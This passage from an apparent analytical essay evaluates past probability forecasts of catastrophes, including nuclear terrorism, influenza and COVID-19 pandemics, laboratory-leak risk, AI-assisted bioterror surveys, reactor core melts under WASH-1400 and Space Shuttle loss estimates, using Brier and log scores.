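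The Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* reads the commission's forecast more narrowly, as predicting a "successful terrorist nuclear or biological attack". That is the fairest version to score, and by that standard the forecast failed. Scoring Lugar's chemical question also depends on which attacks count. Booker and colleagues count none of the forecast attacks as having happened, but insurgents in Iraq blew up several trucks carrying chlorine in 2007. Those attacks were probably excluded because the blasts caused most of the deaths.

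The commission called an attack "more likely than not" but did not say what probability it meant. If it meant 51%, its Brier score is 0.26 without an attack and 0.24 with one, so whether an attack occurred hardly affects the score. If it meant 90%, the score is 0.81 without an attack and 0.01 with one. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objects that the commission never explained, in over 100 pages, how it reached the forecast. According to the Arms Control Association, Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, also criticized the prediction.

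### Bunn's multiplication

Bunn explained how he calculated his estimate. He assumed that two terrorist groups were capable of a nuclear attack and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt could follow one of four routes.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
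|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

A group that succeeded would then have a 40% chance of making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and exploding it. The rest is multiplication and compounding:

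chance per attempt = 20% × 40% × 70% = 5.6%

chance per year = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4%

chance in ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 29%

Bunn's estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts he assumed. He counted three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, which would give each group a 10% to 20% chance of making an attempt in any year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the known attempts alone, the ten-year risk falls to between 11% and 21%.

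If Bunn's inputs had also held in the past, two such groups would have made about nine attempts in fifteen years, and about two of those would have obtained a weapon or the material for one. Bunn knew of no confirmed theft instigated by terrorists, and of no seizure of stolen material that seemed to involve a real buyer. With those inputs, the chance that all nine attempts would fail was 13%. A success could have stayed secret, but the lack of any known success suggests that the inputs were somewhat too high.

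The model is meant for comparing policies. Bunn calculates that better security at nuclear sites would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14% by halving the chance of theft and making purchases and attempts rarer. He also claims that a modestly successful counterterrorism campaign would cut it to 9.4%, but he mistakenly used the annual probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% probability per attempt, and the correct figure is 15%.

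### Mueller's chain

John Mueller, who thinks people also exaggerated the danger of nuclear war, reached a far lower figure by multiplying more steps. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), he argued that a plot must succeed at every step, from stealing and moving the material to building the bomb and setting it off. Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, describes the argument as having twenty steps. If each step has a one in two chance of success, the plot has about one chance in a million of succeeding. If each has a one in three chance, the plot has one chance in 3.5 billion.

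*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) contrasts Mueller's estimate of the probability of nuclear terrorism, one in three billion, with Allison's, more than one in two. It treats both as annual probabilities, but Allison's covered a decade and Mueller's is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Estimates for the same period are still very far apart. At Bunn's figure of six attempts a decade, Mueller's lower estimate gives a ten-year risk of one in 580 million, compared with Bunn's 29%.

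Almost all of this gap comes from the number of steps. Bunn's 5.6% per attempt is equivalent to twenty steps with an 87% chance of success each. Few people could say with any confidence whether a competent group's chance of smuggling uranium across a border, for example, is 87% or 33%. An error of that size in a single step changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.6, but the same error in all twenty steps changes it by a factor of about 200 million.

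The twenty steps are not independent either. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 95% chance of completing each step, while the other half are incompetent and have a 5% chance. The average chance at the first step is 50%, and using that figure for all twenty steps gives a one-in-a-million chance of success. But competent groups complete all twenty steps 36% of the time, so a group picked at random has an 18% chance. A group that has already stolen uranium and hired physicists is probably more competent than average, so its chance at the next step should be higher. Groups may also be able to retry a step that fails.

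Bunn's shorter chain has the opposite weakness, because its single 40% probability for building a bomb covers recruiting, machining, testing and secrecy. This makes it easy to overlook how many things could go wrong. His overall estimate seems too high, but Mueller's one in 3.5 billion is much less believable, because it requires near certainty about twenty guesses and their independence. Anyone who gives Bunn's model even a 1% chance of being right has to accept a ten-year risk of at least about 0.3%.

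The decade without a nuclear terrorist attack favours Mueller's estimate over Bunn's by only 1.4 to one, which is too little to settle which is right. Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little relevant data to give it a meaningful probability, and that models are useful mainly for showing where analysts disagree. This is too strong as a general rule, because the record is strong evidence against an estimate of 20% a year.

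The disagreement matters for policy. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so even a 1% risk per decade means an expected loss of $40 billion. At Mueller's lower probability, the expected loss is about $7,000.

### Did the warnings lower the risk?

Allison and the commission attached conditions to their forecasts, so they can argue that governments acted and prevented the attack. According to Allison, the number of countries with material usable in weapons fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 by 2016, and more than fifty civilian reactors shut down or stopped using highly enriched uranium after 2004. Ukraine had enough such material for fifteen bombs in 2010 and had sent it all away by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. American forces and their allies also killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders.

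The defence that security work lowered the risk is better than most failed forecasters have, but Allison doesn't fully rely on it. His 2018 article lists both the improvements and new dangers, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of most Russian–American work on nuclear security, and he judges the risk as high as before. If that is right, the security work did not lower the overall risk, and he lost his bets by chance. He also admits that he may have "slipped from analysis to advocacy", and says the case for action is the same whether the odds are 51% or 15%.

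The timing also weakens the argument that preventive measures explain why the forecast attacks did not happen. The campaign against al-Qaeda began in 2001, so forecasters in 2004 should already have allowed for it. The summits at which leaders promised to secure their nuclear material began only in 2010, and the sites were more vulnerable before then. Bunn noted that some research reactors with bomb-grade uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence, yet he knew of no confirmed terrorist raid to steal from one. The simplest explanation for what he called "something of a puzzle" is that few groups tried.

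Terrorists also failed to carry out much easier attacks. Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* asks why al-Qaeda should manage an atomic bomb when it had not carried out even a shooting at an American shopping mall since 2001. Allison himself writes that no terrorist attack in the United States had killed more than 100 people in the sixteen years after September 11, and he thinks poor organization was the terrorists' main weakness. Better protection of uranium cannot explain why there were so few large attacks with guns and ordinary explosives, though better policing and intelligence might.

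Captured documents and interrogations could help separate these explanations. If they showed several serious attempts that failed because of guards, detectors or informers, the warnings would deserve some of the credit. If they instead showed that groups talked about nuclear weapons but rarely tried to get them, Bunn's estimate of 0.6 attempts a year would have been too high from the start. If the warnings helped, thefts should also have fallen fastest in the countries that improved their security most. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of stolen and smuggled material, but Downes and Hobbs caution that governments report to it voluntarily, so a fall in recorded thefts could also mean fewer governments were reporting them.

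## Pandemic forecasts before and after COVID-19

In 2020, a pandemic that killed millions of people arrived within the period that existing pandemic forecasts covered, whereas the nuclear attacks that forecasters warned of after 1945 and after 2001 have not happened. Pandemic forecasters can also learn from many smaller outbreaks, but their best-known early forecast was a false alarm.

### The 1976 swine flu decision

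In February 1976, government laboratories identified a new influenza virus in samples from army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus and had spread among more than 200 recruits, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it. The committee that advised the American government on vaccines met on 10 March to discuss it. According to *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of a 1978 study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, nobody at the meeting thought the chance of a pandemic was negligible. Most seem to have privately put the chance at 2% to 20%, while the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely.

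Nobody argued about these numbers at the meeting. Neustadt and Fineberg collected them in interviews after everyone knew the outcome, and hindsight may have lowered them. But Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet used an epidemic probability of 10% in their 1976 cost-benefit analysis of vaccination, so the range is believable.

David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control, wrote in a memo that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu that winter. He proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months, and President Ford agreed. Sencer and Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond the base. Doctors found that more vaccinated people than expected had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and officials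 suspended the program on 16 December. A new secretary of health dismissed Sencer two months later.

The private estimates scored well. A 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 when the event doesn't happen, and a 2% forecast has 0.0004. The outcome was only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower figure, which is too small a difference to tell which adviser was right. Kilbourne's "very likely" did worse, although it can't be scored exactly because it isn't a number.

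Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist on the committee, offered one argument for a high probability, that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. Only the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 were well documented. With the uniform prior described earlier, three pandemics from three new strains would imply an 80% chance that the next new strain would cause one. But scientists knew about those three strains because they had caused pandemics. A new strain that infected a few hundred people in 1930 and died out would probably have left no record, so the reference class contained mostly strains that had caused pandemics.

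The choice between 2% and 20% greatly affected whether vaccination was worth its cost. Schoenbaum and colleagues calculated that at 10%, vaccinating adults aged 25 and over would be worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted. If costs are fixed and benefits are proportional to the probability, the required share falls to about 30% at a probability of 20%, while at 2% the program would not pay for itself even if everyone accepted.

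Ford never heard such a calculation. In *Reflections*, a later chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg report that Sencer and his superior Theodore Cooper were proud of refusing to put numbers on the risk. They told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability "unknown". The virus had not reappeared by summer, which should have lowered anyone's estimate, but Ford had none to revise. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred numbers, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. Failing that, they wanted officials to state beforehand what evidence would change the plan. Russell Alexander, a committee member, had asked about this in March but got no answer.

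### From small outbreaks to large ones

Forecasters have not been able to predict which virus will cause the next pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) point out in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain of influenza in advance. Most quantitative work therefore estimates how often pandemics of a given size occur, regardless of the virus.

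Estimates of how often influenza pandemics occur depend on what is counted. Sencer wrote in his memo that severe epidemics or pandemics of influenza came about every ten years, or a chance of roughly 10% a year. The virologist Ron Fouchier later put the interval between natural influenza pandemics at thirty years, or about 3% a year. The shorter interval also encouraged people to call pandemics "overdue", a claim Sencer and Millar encountered again in 2005. If the rate is constant, a long gap doesn't make a pandemic more likely in the following year.

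Counting pandemics also reveals little about deaths, because pandemics differ so much in size. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) used an exceedance probability function, a curve showing the annual chance that a pandemic will kill at least a given number of people. The area under the curve is the expected number of deaths per year. For influenza, they estimated about 720,000 deaths and losses of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income.

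Very different dangers can produce that average. A 10% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 7.2 million people gives 720,000 expected deaths a year, and so does a 1% chance of one that kills 72 million. The two differ in how likely the deadliest pandemics are, and there are few or no past cases of those.

Analysts usually fill this gap by fitting a curve to the outbreaks they do have and extending it. For many kinds of disaster the curve is roughly a power law:

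rate of outbreaks of size x or more = rate of outbreaks of size s or more × (x / s)^(−α)

Here s is a size that outbreaks reach often enough to be counted, and the exponent α determines how fast the rate falls as outbreaks get larger. A small α means a heavy tail, in which enormous outbreaks are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose that an outbreak killing at least 10,000 people begins once a year on average. The table shows the rates the formula then gives for much larger outbreaks.

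| Exponent α | At least 10 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% a year | 0.32% a year |
| 0.71 | 0.74% a year | 0.028% a year |
| 1 | 0.1% a year | 0.001% a year |

A thin-tailed curve such as the exponential, fitted to the same small outbreaks, could make a pandemic with 10 million deaths look practically impossible. If the curve is heavy-tailed, modest changes in the tail exponent α change the estimated probability about thirtyfold for a pandemic with 10 million deaths and about three hundredfold for one with a billion.

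The middle row uses the exponent that Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) found in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, published after COVID-19 began. They measured the intensity of epidemics since 1600 as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Epidemics ten times as intense were about a fifth as common. They put the chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime at about 38%, equivalent to 0.6% a year over 75 years. They also warned that the annual probability of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, because diseases are crossing from animals to people more often.

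When the exponent is below one, averages like Fan and colleagues' 720,000 depend mainly on pandemics larger than any in the data, and on where the analyst cuts off the curve. If pandemics ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as many expected deaths as the step before. The sum keeps growing until the steps reach a pandemic that kills the whole world's population.

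*Using Extreme Value Theory Approaches to Forecast the Probability of Outbreak*, which applies similar methods to monthly influenza cases in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, describes extrapolation beyond the observed data as reliable. This is true only if large outbreaks follow the same curve as small ones, which is doubtful for pandemics. Isolating patients may end a local outbreak, but it cannot end one that has reached every continent. Medicine and the speed of travel have also changed since 1600.

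Simulation can partly account for this. *Global health 2050* describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who separately estimate the chance that a pandemic starts, typically when a virus passes from an animal to a person, and the chance that it spreads. They use these estimates to simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. Many of the simulated pandemics are severe, but the inputs still come from the same short history.

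### How much one pandemic can confirm

The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. That toll exceeds the 10-million-death threshold for a global catastrophe, but it is about 0.2% of humanity, far below the 10% threshold. It is about 21 times Fan and colleagues' estimate of expected annual deaths.

They modelled influenza, and COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus, so the pandemic did not directly test their forecast. Anyone who had read it as an estimate of all pandemic risk would have been looking at the wrong family of viruses. But their broader argument, that governments were spending too little on a danger with a large average cost, looks much stronger after 2020.

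COVID-19 was the only pandemic in the hundred years up to 2020 to kill more than 10 million people within a few years. (HIV/AIDS has killed more, but over decades.) At a constant annual rate of 1%, the chance of exactly one such pandemic in a century is 37%. At 0.5% it is 30% and at 2% it is 27%, so the record is only weak evidence for any of these rates over the others. Given one event in a hundred years, the usual 95% interval for the annual rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.6%. Marani and colleagues' figure is well inside that interval, as almost any specialist's estimate would be.

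COVID-19 is much better evidence against very low forecasts. A pandemic's arrival in a given year favours an annual forecast of 1% over one of 0.1% by ten to one. By comparison, 81 years without nuclear war favour an annual forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one. Over the century to 2020, which included 99 years without such a pandemic, the pandemic record still favours 1% over 0.1% by about four to one. A forecaster who had put the annual risk of such a pandemic at one in a million would have received one of the worst log scores available.

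The estimate also depends on the decision to start counting just after 1918. Starting in 1900 would give two such pandemics in about 120 years and a best estimate of about 1.7% a year.

### Accidental release from laboratories

Some virologists modify animal influenza viruses to learn what would let them spread among people, and critics fear that one of these viruses could escape. In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for such work until it had assessed the risk. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Inglesby, a specialist in health security, supported the pause and offered a sample calculation:

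annual risk = chance that a worker gets infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

Lipsitch and Inglesby based the first input on American records from high-containment laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. They took the second, 5% to 60%, from simple models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory each year. They also calculated a risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker, using records from a federal research institute.

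One paper put the possible death toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, a range that was later corrected. The paper assumed that 24% to 38% of 7 billion people would be infected and that 1% to 60% of those infected would die, which gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied using the same formula with inputs chosen for his own laboratory in Rotterdam. He concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His highest figure, about 3 in 100 billion a year, is roughly 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest. The table shows where the gap comes from.

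| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers per laboratory | About 34, the average in the records | 10 | 3.4 times lower |
| Infections in the records | 4 | Fewer than 1, because none involved a virus | 4 times lower |
| Stricter containment and training | No adjustment | Assumed to cut infections tenfold | 10 times lower |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | 65% protection | 2.9 times lower |
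| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% protection | 5 times lower |
| Less virus given off by a treated worker | No adjustment | Assumed hundredfold reduction | 100 times lower |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | One contact instead of about 100 | 100 times lower |
| Virus less contagious in people | No adjustment | Assumed twofold reduction | 2 times lower |

Fouchier had good reason not to apply the average for ordinary laboratories to his own, which had sealed cabinets, staff who worked in pairs with animals, and regular inspections. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed better containment and vaccination among the reasons their figures might be too high. However, some of Fouchier's reductions are hard to defend.

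He dropped the four infections from the count because none involved a virus, but kept all the years of work with bacteria in the total. He also treated zero infections as "less than one", though by the 3/n rule a record of zero is compatible with a rate three times higher. He acknowledged that the records mix high-containment laboratories with others, which makes the true rate for high-containment laboratories higher than his figure.

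More seriously, several safeguards work only if somebody notices the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about it won't take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Fouchier multiplied the two reductions, 5 and 100, to get a factor of 500, but if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the combined factor is only about 10. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, objected to the first half of the calculation in particular. He contrasted Fouchier's one infection per million laboratory-years with two per thousand, a figure derived from statistics on infections that laboratories had failed to detect or report.

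Experience can't support a number as low as Fouchier's. He noted that a decade of such studies had produced no recorded infections. For a laboratory with ten workers, ten years without an infection put an upper limit of about 3% a year on each worker's risk, which is about 300,000 times his estimate. Like Mueller's twenty-step chain for nuclear terrorism, Fouchier's calculation multiplies many plausible reductions into an implausibly low risk. Someone who gives Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure even a 0.1% chance of being right should put the pandemic risk at one in ten million a year or higher, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

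Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates are also rough, but they are lower, which leaves less room for overestimation. About 18 federally funded projects might have met the definition of the paused research at the time. If each occupied one laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply a 0.2% to 1.8% chance of an accidental pandemic each year. Fouchier's figures would put the chance at practically zero. He thought natural pandemics were a far greater danger, but admitted that nobody knows whether the influenza epidemic of 1977 began with a laboratory accident. Fouchier worked in the field and held a related patent, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked that people without a stake in the research direct the official assessment.

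### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017, Martin Rees and Steven Pinker made a bet that might have tested such forecasts. Rees predicted that one incident of bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before 2021. The loser would give 400 dollars to charity. Rees thought that advances in biotechnology would enable thousands or even millions of people, including individuals acting alone, to cause a catastrophe. Pinker thought that people overestimate disasters they can easily imagine.

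COVID-19 met every condition of the bet except possibly the one about its cause. It caused well over a million casualties in the required time, so the outcome depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or spread naturally from an animal to people. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to lose and thought this would probably be the wrong result. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the betting period had ended without a settlement. The same year, Rees and Pinker discussed in *Wagering on catastrophe* whether it was time to decide a winner.

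The origin of the virus is still disputed, so there is no agreement on whether Rees's prediction was right, even though its deadline passed more than five years ago. The 2008 commission's forecast of a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was hard to score because its terms were loose. Rees's bet had fairly precise terms, but scoring it depends on a fact that investigators may never establish. Someone who thinks a laboratory origin is 30% likely can give only a 30% chance that Rees was right.

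### AI and human-caused epidemics

The largest set of open forecasts about deliberate or accidental epidemics comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a report carried by WISH Pittsburgh. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again assuming each of thirteen hypothetical advances in AI.

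The specialists' median baseline estimate was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

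The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That was about two months after the survey closed and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

Respondents who stood by their conditional forecasts should then have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey the institute ran later in 2025 of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists. The median was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The two panels may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people did not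 think the risk was five times higher once an AI had passed the test. They may have decided that an AI's ability to answer questions about experiments was a poor guide to its ability to help someone carry them out.

A trial by the nonprofit Active Site supported that view. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the AI models of mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't exclude a sizeable effect in either direction, and the 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did somewhat better on four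 of the five individual tasks.

The panel had forecast the results in advance, and most of its members expected too much of both the novices and the AI.

| Median forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. The virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to learn. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

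Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the trial, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that narrowed considerably afterward. Respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the narrowing may have come from copying.

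*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a separate model and gives estimates of similar size. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also did well in a study of attack planning. The added risk is about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic.

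All these figures depend on a baseline that nobody has been able to check. That baseline, 0.3% a year, means an average of one human-caused epidemic of this size every 333 years. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, there has been at least one in the past fifty years, and 0.3% looks too low even without accounting for AI. The figures also depend on who was surveyed. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* dismisses an earlier survey partly because its participants already worried about existential risks. The 2025 study drew some of its specialists from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so the same objection applies to it, though less strongly.

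The panel's forecasts for future trials will be easier to score. The median respondent expected that if researchers repeated the experiment with newer models, 7% of the novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded in a trial, compared with 5% of those without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% a year.

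## Calculated risks of reactors, the Space Shuttle, colliders and asteroids

The fault trees that Barrett and colleagues applied to nuclear war came from engineering, where analysts can compare some of their calculations with a record of failures. Reactor meltdowns and spacecraft losses are far smaller than civilizational catastrophes, but the world has run hundreds of reactors for decades, and NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times. These records provide a rare test of how well experts calculate the risk of accidents they have hardly ever seen.

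### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the worst possible accident at a civilian reactor. The consequences looked alarming, and nobody could say how likely they were. Bartel (2016) writes in *WASH-1400*, a history written for the commission's successor, that some experts refused to give a probability because doing so would support the idea that anyone could calculate one.

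In the 1960s the commission hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. Using the little operating experience available, the firm estimated that one could happen as often as once in 500 years of operation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission published neither this estimate nor another from the firm, reported by Bartel, of between 10^-16 and 10^-8 a year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

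In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished work. The commission refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

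Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. The fault trees supplied the chance that each system would fail, using data on pumps, valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes. The two together give

core melts per year = sum over accident sequences of (initial failures per year × chance that the safety systems fail)

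If a pipe broke once in 1,000 years, for example, and the emergency cooling failed one time in 100, that sequence would melt a core once in 100,000 years. The team added up all the sequences it had identified and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. With 100 American reactors, the number the team expected by 1980, the chance of a melt was one in 200 each year. The team estimated that its accident probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

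In 1975 there was too little operating experience to confirm or refute this figure. American reactors of the same type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the 3/n rule, that puts an upper limit of 1.5% a year on the rate per reactor, which is 300 times the team's estimate. The executive summary still made the risk sound well established. It gave the chance of 100 reactors killing a thousand people as one in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite hitting an American population center.

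Members of Congress criticized the summary, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had pushed the estimate up by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and pushed it down by handling common-cause failures badly. The reviewers were certain that the error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much.

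Common-cause failures matter so much because safety systems rely on backups. Suppose a plant has two pumps and needs only one, and each fails to start one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. If one failure in ten comes from something that disables both, such as bad maintenance, they fail together about one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

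In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in its cooling system stopped, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. A relief valve then stuck open and let the cooling water escape, while the control panel indicated that the valve had closed.

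American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At a rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was only 2%. But Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, and it exposed the public to little radiation, as the team expected of most core melts. The team seems to have been better at finding the ways a reactor could fail than at estimating how often it would.

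### How many core melts?

The record since then includes Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but the observed rate depends on what counts as one event and which reactors are included. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts three to five core melts, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are one event or three. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes less famous accidents and finds ten, counting Fukushima as one, in the 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021. The last column of the table shows how surprising each count would be if the 1975 estimate were right.

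| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors cooled by ordinary water | 1 | About 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| World, the three major accidents | 3 | About 19,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 7% |
| World, the same with Fukushima as three | 5 | About 19,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 0.3% |
| World, all core damage | 10 | About 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | Less than 1 in 10 million |

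The American row is the fairest test, because Rasmussen's team studied only American designs, and only two plants in detail. On that record the estimate may well have been right. The Chernobyl accident is substantial evidence about the risk of nuclear power but little evidence about the team's calculation, because the reactor was a very different Soviet type. The Fukushima reactors were much closer to American ones. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns there, so they were not independent, and the 0.3% overstates the evidence against the estimate. But the reviewers had worried about exactly this sort of common cause. Sornette and colleagues note that such analyses usually treat each reactor by itself and neglect disasters that strike a whole site.

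People who wanted a lower rate could also get one by choosing which reactors to count. An article in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), compared the prediction with three sets of data, the largest of which added the US Navy's reactors to the world's civilian ones. It concluded that the core-melt figure could not be too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high. If that applied to core melts, the true rate would be one in 240,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of at least one melt in 5,000 American reactor-years would be about 2%.

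*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) points out that there is no authoritative and complete public record of reactor accidents, so every count involves choices. Most choices in the table still give a rate between one in 2,000 and one in 6,000, or three to ten times the 1975 estimate. That error is serious for a safety calculation but small compared with the disagreements over nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents, where estimates differed by factors of millions.

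The calculations were less accurate about the size of accidents. Sornette and colleagues compared the losses predicted by the older studies with 99 real incidents and found that accidents costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as predicted. The real losses followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, almost the same as the one Marani and colleagues found for epidemics. After Chernobyl, better safety reduced the rate of incidents by roughly 70% but did not detectably change the share that became very large.

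A constant historical rate may also overstate the risk, since operators improve old reactors. In 1990 the NRC published new calculations for the two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied. The median estimates were lower, partly because the plants' operators had changed equipment and procedures over the previous fifteen years and partly because the methods had advanced.

Two forecasts based on the accident record have reached their deadlines without the accidents they described, though neither result is strong evidence that the forecasters were wrong. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, saw little or no sign that operators were learning from experience, and warned that more than one such accident could happen within a decade. With about 450 reactors running, their rate implied 1.2 melts by early 2026. None happened, and at that rate the chance of none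 was 30%. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, although its data showed costly accidents becoming less frequent per reactor. No such accident happened, so the forecast gets a log score of 0.69, the same as a coin toss.

### The Space Shuttle

The estimates for the Space Shuttle differed by much more, though they came from within one organisation. On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He observed in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch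 a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

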